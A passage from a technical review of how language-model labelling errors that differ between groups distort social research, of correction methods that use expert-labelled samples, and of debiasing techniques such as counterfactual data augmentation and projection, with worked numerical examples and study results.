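| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 6 |

The examples helped Gemma and Llama but made Mistral worse, and five per category made OLMo worse too. Llama's results also show a weakness in $\Delta_{LB}$. With three examples, this measure of bias fell from 10.3 points to 1.5, but the number of errors only fell from 35 to 34. The model made fewer false accusations but missed 15 attacks on civilians, having missed none before, so a human rights organisation might well prefer the original model.

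The choice of examples may have influenced these results. All five examples of violence against civilians describe attacks by soldiers, police or other security forces, which could teach a model to associate the label with the state. Muki and Owolabi do not report how the examples affected the gaps between state and non-state actors.

### Proposed remedies

Muki and Owolabi recommend fine-tuning models to treat state and non-state actors equally, testing the models against loaded wording before use, and having people review uncertain cases. They did not test whether such fine-tuning works.

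The effect of requiring a model to treat state and non-state actors equally would depend on the definition of equality. To give both groups equal rates of violence labels in Nigeria, a model would have to wrongly label about 150 events as attacks by state forces, miss about 150 attacks by non-state groups, or do some of both. Equal error rates are a more sensible target, and would address AfroConfliBERT's excess of false violence labels for state forces in Cameroon.

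Muki and Owolabi estimate that, even with the strongest models, people would need to check about 47% of Cameroonian cases to keep accuracy above 80%. That estimate is based on results from Mistral, a general-purpose model. Both adapted models exceeded 94% accuracy on the Cameroonian test without any review, but the test may overlap with their training data, so it is uncertain how well they would do on new events.

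## How labelling errors that differ between groups distort social research

Researchers in many fields, including conflict research, use a model's labels as data. An economist might have FinBERT score the tone of thousands of earnings calls and then compare companies run by men with those run by women. A political scientist might have a language model mark hostile posts and ask whether one party's supporters write more of them. Researchers usually compare the model's labels with human labels on some of the texts, report the model's accuracy, and then analyse its labels as if they were correct.

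*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used text classifiers in this way. Of these, 85% reported a measure of the classifier's performance, but only 19% mentioned that its mistakes could cause measurement error, and only one study corrected for them.

Differential misclassification occurs when a classifier's error rates vary with another variable in the analysis, such as the group an author belongs to. It can distort a comparison between groups even when overall accuracy is high, because accuracy is averaged over all texts and doesn't show how errors differ between groups. The evidence on it comes from general-purpose language models and a toxicity classifier, not from models built for finance or conflict, but unequal error rates can distort comparisons made with any classifier.

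### A false gap of eight points

Suppose that 20% of the posts from each of two groups, A and B, are hostile. A classifier correctly flags 80% of the hostile posts in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts from group A and 15% of those from group B, perhaps because it misclassifies group B's slang as insults. The table shows the result for 1,000 posts from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
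|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged, of the hostile posts | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Harmless posts | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged, of the harmless posts | 40 (5%) | 120 (15%) |
| Flagged in total | 200 (20%) | 280 (28%) |
| Labelled correctly | 920 (92%) | 840 (84%) |

The classifier is 88% accurate overall, yet group B appears to be 8 percentage points more hostile than group A when there is no difference at all. If a share $\pi$ of posts is hostile in both groups, and the false positive rates are $f_A$ and $f_B$, the false gap is

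$$(1 - \pi)(f_B - f_A) = 0.80 \times (0.15 - 0.05) = 0.08$$

The gap grows as the behaviour becomes rarer. If only 2% of posts were hostile, the same classifier would produce a gap of 9.8 points.

Collecting more posts makes the false gap look more convincing. With 1,000 posts per group, the gap is about four standard errors from zero, and with 100,000 it is about 42.

Error rates that are the same in both groups cannot create a gap where none exists, but they shrink a real one. If the classifier had an 80% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate in both groups, a true gap of 10 points would appear as $10 \times (0.80 - 0.05) = 7.5$ points.

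### The same errors in a regression

Researchers often compare groups with a regression, which can also take account of other variables. Let $Y$ be a post's true label (1 for hostile, 0 for harmless), and let $W$ be the classifier's label. Then $W$ equals $Y$ plus an error, $W - Y$. In a least squares regression, the coefficient on the author's group divides in the same way:

$$\hat\beta_{W} = \hat\beta_{Y} + \hat\beta_{W-Y}$$

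Each $\hat\beta$ is the coefficient when its subscript is the outcome variable. In the example, the true coefficient $\hat\beta_Y$ is zero. The average error is 0 in group A, because 40 missed posts offset 40 false alarms, and 0.08 in group B. The estimated effect is therefore 0.08. Adding control variables helps only if they account for the classifier's errors.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 448,000 comments from news sites. People had labelled each comment for toxicity and for whether it disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, matched the human toxicity labels 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. The correlation between error and disclosure was only 0.12.

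That was enough to change the results of two regressions. In the one predicting toxicity, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic with Perspective's labels, but the human labels showed no detectable effect. In the one predicting identity disclosure, using Perspective's labels as an explanatory variable obscured a direct relationship between disclosure and likes.

Misclassification can reverse the sign of an estimated effect, although many researchers assume it can only weaken the effect, which would make their findings conservative. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that this assumption holds for a least squares regression with one explanatory variable and errors unrelated to the outcome, but not in general. In one of their simulations, the uncorrected estimate had the wrong sign when a 74% accurate classifier measured an explanatory variable and the classifier's errors depended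 on the outcome.

They propose a correction called maximum likelihood adjustment, which uses human-labelled texts to model how the classifier's label depends on the true label and the other variables. For every remaining text, it weights each of the two possible true labels by its probability. Of the four correction methods they tested, only this one gave estimates that approached the true value in all four simulated scenarios. However, the researcher has to specify correctly how the errors depend on the other variables.

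### How often the conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They had 18 general-purpose models perform 37 labelling tasks from published social science, using several prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model labels and compared the results at the 5% significance level.

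| Source of labels | Reported a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they do not. The larger models missed and reversed far fewer differences than the smallest one, but they produced false differences just as often. Random labels seldom produced false differences, because errors unrelated to the groups tend to cancel out. The models' false-difference rate of about 26% therefore suggests that their errors often differed between the groups, as in the worked example.

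Some of these disagreements are minor. If human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are almost identical. Wrong conclusions were most common near the significance threshold but were still frequent far from it. The figures also do not measure demographic bias specifically. About half the comparisons grouped texts by information about the text or its author, such as party or sex, and the others grouped them by keyword.

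Accurate labelling only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Researchers can also often get the result they want by choosing a particular model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

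### Errors that models share, and errors that cancel out

Using several models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) used four general-purpose models, each with five prompts, to label 2,459 YouTube replies to news videos and test whether replies to satire were more or less rational than replies to other videos. The human labels showed no significant link between satire and rationality. Every combination of model and prompt showed a positive link, and most of these results differed significantly from the human one.

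Most combinations were about 85% accurate. All 20 matched the human label on about 20% of replies. If each had made independent errors on 15% of replies, all 20 would have matched it on only $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%. On many of the other replies, the models agreed with one another but not with the human coders. A majority vote among models would keep such shared errors.

Choosing the most accurate model did not help either. For rationality, the combinations with higher F1 scores had larger errors in the estimated link with satire. Stolwijk and colleagues presented rationality because it illustrated their findings most clearly, so the effect may be weaker for the other qualities they studied.

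In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters on six sets of tweets. The table shows the results for hate speech with a neutral prompt. People had labelled 43.0% of these tweets as hateful.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Estimated share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
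| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's estimate is exactly right because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. Whether they cancel depends on how common hate speech is. If 20% of one group's tweets and 60% of another's were hateful, a model with Zephyr's error rates would label 33% and 51% as hateful, shrinking the gap from 40 percentage points to 18. A researcher who had checked only the overall percentage would not expect this distortion.

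The models also understated opposition to abortion. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets on that subject as opposed, but Zephyr found 27.9% and the other two found 43.9%. Asking the models to pay attention to safety and fairness lowered Zephyr's and Mistral's estimates further.

Kotte attributes these patterns to social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the socially approved answer instead of the accurate one. On this account, one model avoids the label "hate speech" because it is unpleasant, while another overuses it to avoid seeming permissive. An explanation that covers both too few and too many hate-speech labels is hard to test, and the three models differ in training data and design as well as alignment training. Whatever the cause, the measured errors show that replacing one small model with another could nearly double the reported amount of hate speech.

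### Agreement with different groups of annotators

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models reproduce some people's judgements more than others' on such topics. The study used four datasets that record who labelled each text: two on toxicity, one on offensiveness and one on politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all general-purpose models, labelled the same texts with three prompts each, producing 75,223 labels. Brown and colleagues then tested whether an annotator's sex, race or education predicted agreement with the model.

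The differences were small and inconsistent. The estimated probabilities of agreement ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference for either group. The models' labels tended to agree more with those of white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but less on toxicity. Within a dataset, the difference was usually in the same direction for all three models, which suggests that the texts or the pool of annotators caused it.

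Disagreement among annotators was by far the strongest predictor. This is partly automatic, because when annotators split evenly over whether a comment is toxic, a model can agree with only half of them. But Brown and colleagues obtained similar demographic results when they left disagreement out of the analysis, so including it had not masked a large demographic effect.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 general-purpose models, up to GPT-5.5, and labelled 100 texts per study themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, alpha between people averaged 0.61. Alpha between people and each model except the oldest ranged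 from 0.47 to 0.64 on those tasks. The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that also divided the researchers. When the researchers clarified the instructions for one task, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This may be because they removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which left near-perfect agreement on many tasks and little variation to study.

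The study by Brown and colleagues is good evidence against a strong, general tendency for these three models' labels to match those of white, male or college-educated annotators more closely than those of other annotators. It does not rule out an 8-point false gap. First, it measured how often the models agreed with annotators, not the direction of their disagreements. A model could match 75% of the labels from men and 75% of those from women, yet its disagreements with the women could mostly be missed toxic comments, and those with the men mostly harmless comments flagged as toxic. Second, the study compared groups of people who labelled the texts, whereas the groups in the worked example wrote them, and a model can agree equally with every group of annotators and still make more mistakes on texts written by one group.

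Studies of dialect suggest that language models' labelling errors differ between groups. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in African American English as in general American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models labelled the two dialects differently on measures such as anger, toxicity and professional tone. A researcher comparing the emotions of Black and white authors could mistake either pattern for a difference between the authors.

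Errors can also depend on whom a text is about. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people as hate speech, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. Eight of the 13 errors involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and such differences largely disappeared when the wording was the same for every group. In real posts the wording differs, so if one group uses reclaimed slurs more often, a model that misreads them will make more errors about that group, even if the group's identity itself does not affect its labels.

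If irony, slang or reclaimed words make one group's posts harder to interpret, people will disagree more about how to label them, and error rates will differ between groups (differential misclassification).

### Correcting the estimate with a gold sample

A researcher can remove the false gap without improving the classifier. The researcher draws a random sample of texts from each group, has experts label them carefully, and compares their labels with the classifier's to find its average error. The researcher then subtracts that error from the original estimate.

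Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turns this idea into estimates with valid confidence intervals. For a percentage or other average, the basic formula is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - W_j)$$

The first term is the average of the classifier's labels over $N$ posts without expert labels. The second is the average correction over the $n$ posts in the gold sample.

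Suppose experts label 200 posts from each group, and each sample reflects its group exactly. In group B, the classifier misses 8 of the 40 hostile posts and wrongly flags 24 of the 160 harmless ones. The correction is $(8 - 24)/200 = -0.08$, so the estimate falls from 28% to 20%. In group A, it misses 8 and wrongly flags 8, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 20%, the same as group B's corrected estimate.

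Each group needs its own correction. Pooling the 400 gold posts would give both groups the same average correction of −4 points, which would change the estimates to 16% and 24% but leave the false gap at 8 points.

Real samples vary, so the corrected gap has a margin of error. The next table assumes 200 gold posts and 100,000 classifier labels per group.

| Method | Average estimate of the gap | 95% margin of error |
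|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels only | 8 points | ±0.4 points |
| Gold sample only | 0 points | ±7.8 points |
| Gold sample and full correction | 0 points | ±6.7 points |
| Gold sample and weighted correction | 0 points | ±5.8 points |

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out the weighted version, which multiplies the classifier's labels by a number $\lambda$ in both parts of the formula. The estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, and a good choice of $\lambda$ makes it more precise. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a formula for $\lambda$. When classifier labels far outnumber gold labels, it reduces to the covariance of the expert and classifier labels divided by the variance of the classifier labels. The result is 0.75 for group A and 0.52 for group B, where the classifier is less reliable.

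### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for regressions in which the label is the outcome. They call it design-based supervised learning. The researcher first decides the probability $\pi_i$ that each document $i$ enters the gold sample, and experts label the documents drawn. The researcher then splits all the documents into several parts. For each part, a statistical model trained on the gold documents in the other parts predicts the expert label, using the language model's label and any other useful information. These predictions, $\hat g_i$, go into a corrected outcome for every document:

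$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

$R_i$ is 1 if document $i$ is in the gold sample and 0 otherwise. In the last step, the researcher runs the regression with $\tilde Y_i$ in place of the label.

For the 1,000 posts from group B, the prediction is the classifier's own label, and 200 posts have gold labels, so $\pi_i = 0.2$. A harmless gold post that the classifier flagged gets $1 + (0 - 1)/0.2 = -4$, and a hostile one that it missed gets $0 + (1 - 0)/0.2 = 5$. Every other post keeps its label. With 24 gold posts wrongly flagged and 8 missed, the total falls from 280 to $280 - (24 \times 5) + (8 \times 5) = 200$, which is 20% of the posts. Each correction belongs to a particular post, so a regression that includes the author's group automatically applies the right correction to each group.

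The method works because each gold document represents $1/\pi_i$ documents, so the corrections cancel the prediction errors on average, however poor the predictions are. The researcher must know the sampling probabilities, and every document must have some chance of selection. Checking only texts with low-confidence predictions breaks this rule, because errors made with high confidence would never enter the sample. Sampling a small group more heavily is fine if the researcher records the probabilities.

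In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals computed from them without correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested their correction on real datasets, using labels from Flan-UL2, a general-purpose model, and 100 gold labels per dataset. For misinformation, the model was 78% accurate, and uncorrected estimates of its prevalence were off by 9 points. The correction removed this bias and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, from 5.0 with the gold labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, the correction reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points. The corrected estimate remains valid when the model is poor, but the model's labels then add little to the gold labels.

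*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compares design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but its performance varied more between datasets.

### What the correction costs and leaves unchanged

The main drawback is the amount of expert labour required. Reducing the margin of error in the worked example to 2 points would take about 1,700 gold labels per group with the weighted correction, or about 3,100 without the classifier. Zaghouani (2026) points out in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* that researchers working in several languages use a model because good human labels are hard to obtain.

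Correction can also make real differences harder to detect. Baumann and colleagues found that correction methods reduced false findings but could raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. But the mixed labels produced false findings in 30% to 38% of cases, so some of their apparent ability to detect differences was illusory. Baumann and colleagues also found that 1,000 human labels on their own led to fewer wrong conclusions, on average, than any method using a model. This seems to conflict with the gains that Egami and colleagues report, possibly because Egami and colleagues measured the size of the error in an estimate, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance. Researchers who can afford a large gold sample may benefit from checking whether it answers their question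 without a model.

Both methods assume the experts' labels are correct. If the experts wrongly called 5% of group B's harmless posts hostile, but none of group A's, the corrected estimates would show a false gap of 4 points. Such errors are a realistic concern, since *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told that its author probably wrote in African American English.

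Some texts may have no single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest calculating the result twice, counting every ambiguous text first as hostile and then as harmless. If 10% of posts in each group are ambiguous, each group's rate of hostile posts can vary by 10 points and the gap between the groups by 20, which is too much to tell whether an 8-point difference is real.

Even a perfect gold sample corrects only the research finding. The classifier still flags 15% of group B's harmless posts and 5% of group A's, so a website that used it to delete posts would still remove 120 of every 800 harmless posts from group B and 40 of every 800 from group A. Changing those rates would require changing the classifier or how the website uses its labels.

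## Removing bias by changing the training data or the model's representations

Developers who want to change a classifier itself, rather than correct estimates based on its labels, have mainly tried two kinds of debiasing. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the text a model learns from, and projection changes the numbers the model uses to represent text. Most of the evidence on both comes from general-purpose models, especially BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI. Among specialised models, researchers have mainly tried debiasing legal ones.

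### Swapping group terms

CDA has four steps:

1. Write a list of paired terms, such as "he" and "she" or "chairman" and "chairwoman".
2. Find the sentences in the training text that contain a listed term.
3. Copy each sentence, putting the partner in place of every listed term.
4. Train the model further on the originals and the copies together.

For example, the copy of "The chairman said he expected his bank to raise its dividend" is "The chairwoman said she expected her bank to raise its dividend". In the earlier example of sentences about finance chiefs, adding the copies changes the counts from 80 "he" and 20 "she" to 100 of each, so the loss is lowest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8.

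Some developers use counterfactual data substitution, which replaces sentences instead of adding copies. Each text has a set probability of being replaced, such as one half, because replacing all of them would only turn the 80:20 split into 20:80. To prepare Wikipedia passages for further training of BERT, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (*Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, 2020) used a version that also swaps first names.

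Zhang, Larionov and colleagues (2026) point out in *FairLMs* that CDA requires only the training text and a word list, and nothing from the model. Its effect may depend on when developers apply it. Swapping pronouns during pre-training reduced bias in OLMo 2 and Pythia, but balancing the film reviews in Jentzsch and Turan's fine-tuning data had no consistent effect.

### Where swapping fails in financial text

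Financial news is full of named people, and swapping their gender produces false statements. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) turned a news sentence about Timothy Geithner, a former US treasury secretary, into one about "Cynthia Geithner", then repeated it with 29 other pairs of first names. Such errors do little damage in a study of pronouns and jobs, but users expect a financial model to connect names with the right offices and companies. A developer could swap gender only in sentences that name no one, but reports about executives usually name them, so much of the imbalance would remain.

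Swapping can break grammar. In the same example, "give this guy some tips" became "give this feminine some tips". A plain word list will also get some pronouns wrong, because "her" corresponds to "his" in "her bonus" but to "him" in "the board dismissed her". Languages with grammatical gender need more changes. In German, "der Analyst" becomes "die Analystin", and adjectives may have to change as well. Bartl and colleagues found that even their method of measuring bias, which worked in English, did not work in German.

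Nationality terms are the hardest to swap. Swapping them often changes a sentence's economic content, as in the flip tests on financial news, and they appear in 79% of company filings, so much of the text in the swapped copies would be false. Other terms have unrelated financial meanings. One published religious swap replaces "church" with "mosque", which would rename the consumer goods company Church & Dwight, and a racial swap could turn "Black Friday sales" into "White Friday sales".

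### Two tests of CDA

Hossain and colleagues used CDA on BERT and DistilBERT, both general-purpose models. For their main experiment, they took 3,242 news sentences that contained "he" or "she" and one of 60 occupations, including accountant, auditor, broker and analyst. They added a gender-swapped copy of each sentence and trained the models on the combined set for 200 passes.

They judged the outcome by a measure of their own, the mean absolute log of ratio (MALoR). It uses $N = 51$ templates such as "___ dreams of being a good engineer" and the $M = 60$ occupations:

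$$\text{MALoR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

A score of 0 means that, averaged over the templates, the model favours neither pronoun for any occupation. A score of 1 means that one pronoun is typically twice as likely as the other.

| | BERT-base, before | BERT-base, after | BERT-large, before | BERT-large, after |
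|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He" and "she" | 1.27 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| "His" and "her" | 2.51 | 0.36 | 2.55 | 0.47 |
| Male and female names | 1.37 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

For BERT-base, the fall from 1.27 to 0.08 means the favoured pronoun went from about 2.4 times as likely as the other to about 1.06 times as likely.

This change is large, but the test is narrow because it uses the same occupations and pronouns that were used to select the training sentences. It shows that BERT learned from those sentences, but not whether the effect extends to other occupations, to words such as "businesswoman", or to decisions. The formula also averages over templates before taking the absolute value, so a model that strongly favoured "he" in half the templates and "she" in the other half could score zero.

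To check whether debiasing had damaged the models, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned them to classify the sentiment of film reviews. BERT-base classified about 92% of reviews correctly both before and after debiasing. They could not apply the method to RoBERTa or ALBERT because those models' vocabularies split many occupation names into fragments. The 2020 FinBERT trained from scratch also has its own vocabulary, so a developer would need to check it for the same problem.

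*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes Context-CDA, a method intended to make the swapped sentences more natural. It swaps the gender terms and then has a larger model, Llama 3 8B, rewrite each sentence with more context. It then filters the sentences using the smaller model that will be trained on them. For each sentence, it samples several rewordings, groups those with the same meaning, and measures the smaller model's uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability across the groups. It discards the 30% of sentences with the most uncertainty.

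Parihar and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the two sentence-pair tests of stereotypes. In the table, the ideal stereotype score is 50. The language score is StereoSet's $lms$, and the combined score is its $iCAT$.

| Model and method | StereoSet stereotype score | Language score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
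| BERT, CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, original | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Ordinary CDA reduced BERT's stereotyping slightly but lowered its language score by more than 11 points, so its combined score got worse. Context-CDA avoided most of that loss, but BERT still preferred the stereotype in almost 58% of the StereoSet examples. The main advantage of Context-CDA is therefore that it lowers the language score less, since it removes only slightly more bias than ordinary CDA. Parihar and colleagues also measured bias in three tasks, one of which compared how accurately a model identifies men's and women's occupations from their biographies. Across the three tasks, Context-CDA mostly did about as well as ordinary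 CDA.

Neither study compares its results with those of a model trained for equally long on the unswapped text, so some of the changes could come from the extra training.

Context-CDA might suit financial text less well, because the rewriting model may make up a figure or a reason when it adds context to a sentence about a company's debt. The filter removes sentences for which the smaller model's uncertainty is high, which are not necessarily the false ones. Parihar and colleagues suggest adding a fact-checking step in future work.

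### Removing a direction from the representations

Projection changes a model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent words and sentences, rather than its training text. The method is based on the idea that one direction in the vector space corresponds to gender. Removing each vector's component along that direction should leave the rest of its meaning intact.

SentenceDebias, the method that *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020) introduced, starts from word pairs such as "man" and "woman". It finds sentences that contain these words, makes a swapped copy of each, and has the model compute vectors for both versions. A statistical technique called principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these vectors vary most. Call it $g$ and scale it to length 1. For a new sentence with vector $h$, the debiased vector is

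$$h' = h - (h \cdot g)\,g$$

The product $h \cdot g$ measures how far $h$ extends along $g$. Real models use hundreds of numbers per vector, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let $g = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $h = (2,\ 1)$. Then

$$h \cdot g = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$$

$$h' = (2,\ 1) - 2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

The new vector has no component along $g$, since $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$. Developers can remove several directions in the same way, but they usually remove only one, according to *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package for these methods.

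### Why information about a group can survive

A model may represent gender along more than one direction. Suppose "he" and "she" differ only in the first of two numbers, so $g = (1,\ 0)$, but the occupations also differ in the second because they appear near other words with a gender association.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Engineer | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
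| Secretary | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Receptionist | (−2, −3) | (0, −3) |

None of the words now has a component along the gender direction, so a test that measures only that component would find no bias. But the two male-stereotyped jobs are still close together and far from the two female-stereotyped ones, so a classifier could separate the two pairs perfectly using the second number.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found this pattern in real word embeddings. After two debiasing methods had greatly reduced bias as their developers defined it, the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, and Gonen and Goldberg could recover gender from those distances. They concluded that the methods mostly hide the bias. Their experiments used embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors depend on the sentence, but the geometric argument applies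 to both kinds.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the direction the classifier used, and repeats this until a new classifier can no longer predict gender. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that one round is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. In the example above, a second round would remove the second number and leave every word at (0, 0), erasing all other meaning along with gender. Real vectors have many more dimensions, but *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out that each round reduces that number.

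Repetition also removes only what a linear classifier can detect. Suppose that texts about men have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and texts about women have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for texts about men and −1 for texts about women. A neural network that takes the vectors as input could learn this rule.

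Extra rounds of INLP may also distort the representations more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares 35 rounds of INLP with a single, carefully chosen projection. The single projection was about as good at stopping linear classifiers from predicting gender, and it changed the similarities between unrelated words less. But INLP did better on the WEAT association test. Researchers still use INLP and SentenceDebias. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) applies both to a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters.

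### Five techniques compared

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) is an early comparison of CDA, SentenceDebias, INLP, Dropout and Self-Debias. Dropout trains the model further while randomly switching off more of its internal connections than usual. Self-Debias uses a prompt that describes the unwanted bias, finds the words that the prompt makes more likely, and lowers their probability. Meade and colleagues tested how the techniques affected gender, racial and religious bias in BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table shows BERT's stereotype scores on StereoSet, and the language scores of the versions debiased for gender.

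| Technique | Gender | Race | Religion | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 84.2 |
| CDA | 59.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Dropout | 60.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 83.0 |
| INLP | 57.3 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 80.6 |
| Self-Debias | 59.3 | 54.3 | 57.3 | 84.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.4 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 84.2 |

INLP reduced gender bias the most, but it made the scores for race and religion slightly worse and had the lowest language score. Self-Debias was the most consistent, but it changes only word probabilities, not the model's representations, so it can't help a sentiment classifier such as FinBERT.

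The results also depended on the test. CDA slightly lowered BERT's gender score on StereoSet, but raised its average effect size on SEAT, the sentence version of WEAT, from 0.62 to 0.72. On SEAT, CDA also raised GPT-2's effect size for gender from 0.11 to 0.48, but lowered its effect size for race from 0.45 to 0.14.

For GPT-2, SentenceDebias produced the largest fall in gender stereotyping on StereoSet, from 62.7 to 56.1, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity, from 30.2 to 65.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and can be read as the number of equally likely words it is choosing between. An unbiased model would have a stereotype score of 50, but so would random guessing, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the model getting worse at predicting text. On CrowS-Pairs, SentenceDebias moved GPT-2's religion score from 62.9 to 35.2, well past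 the neutral score of 50, though that part of the test has only 105 examples.

CDA lowered BERT's language score by 1.1 points in the study by Meade and colleagues, but by 11.5 points in the study by Parihar and colleagues. Meade and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, while Parihar and colleagues trained on news commentary for dozens of passes, so the drop may depend as much on the text and the length of training as on the swaps. The 2026 study also lists results for Self-Debias and SentenceDebias that match the 2021 figures, except that the two techniques' results for GPT-2 are switched. Even without this error, these results could not be compared fairly with those for Context-CDA, because the original models had different scores in the two studies.

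### Damage that standard benchmarks miss

Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the gender-debiased models on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. BERT's average score was 77.7 before debiasing and between 76.3 and 77.8 afterwards. They suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever useful information debiasing removed.

*The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) offers a less reassuring explanation. Any damage from debiasing for gender should occur mainly on texts that mention women, men or stereotyped occupations, and many GLUE examples mention none of these. If a share $q$ of the examples is affected and accuracy on them falls by $d$ points, the overall score falls by only $q \times d$ points. For example, if accuracy falls by 10 points on 5% of the examples, the overall score falls by half a point.

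Kaneko and colleagues therefore scored the affected examples separately. They debiased BERT-base with CDA, dropout and context debiasing, which trains the model to make its representations of occupations independent of gender. The table shows the change in score after CDA on four of the nine tasks.

| Task | All examples | With female words | With male words | With occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
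| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | −1.36 | −3.42 | −2.01 | −1.45 |
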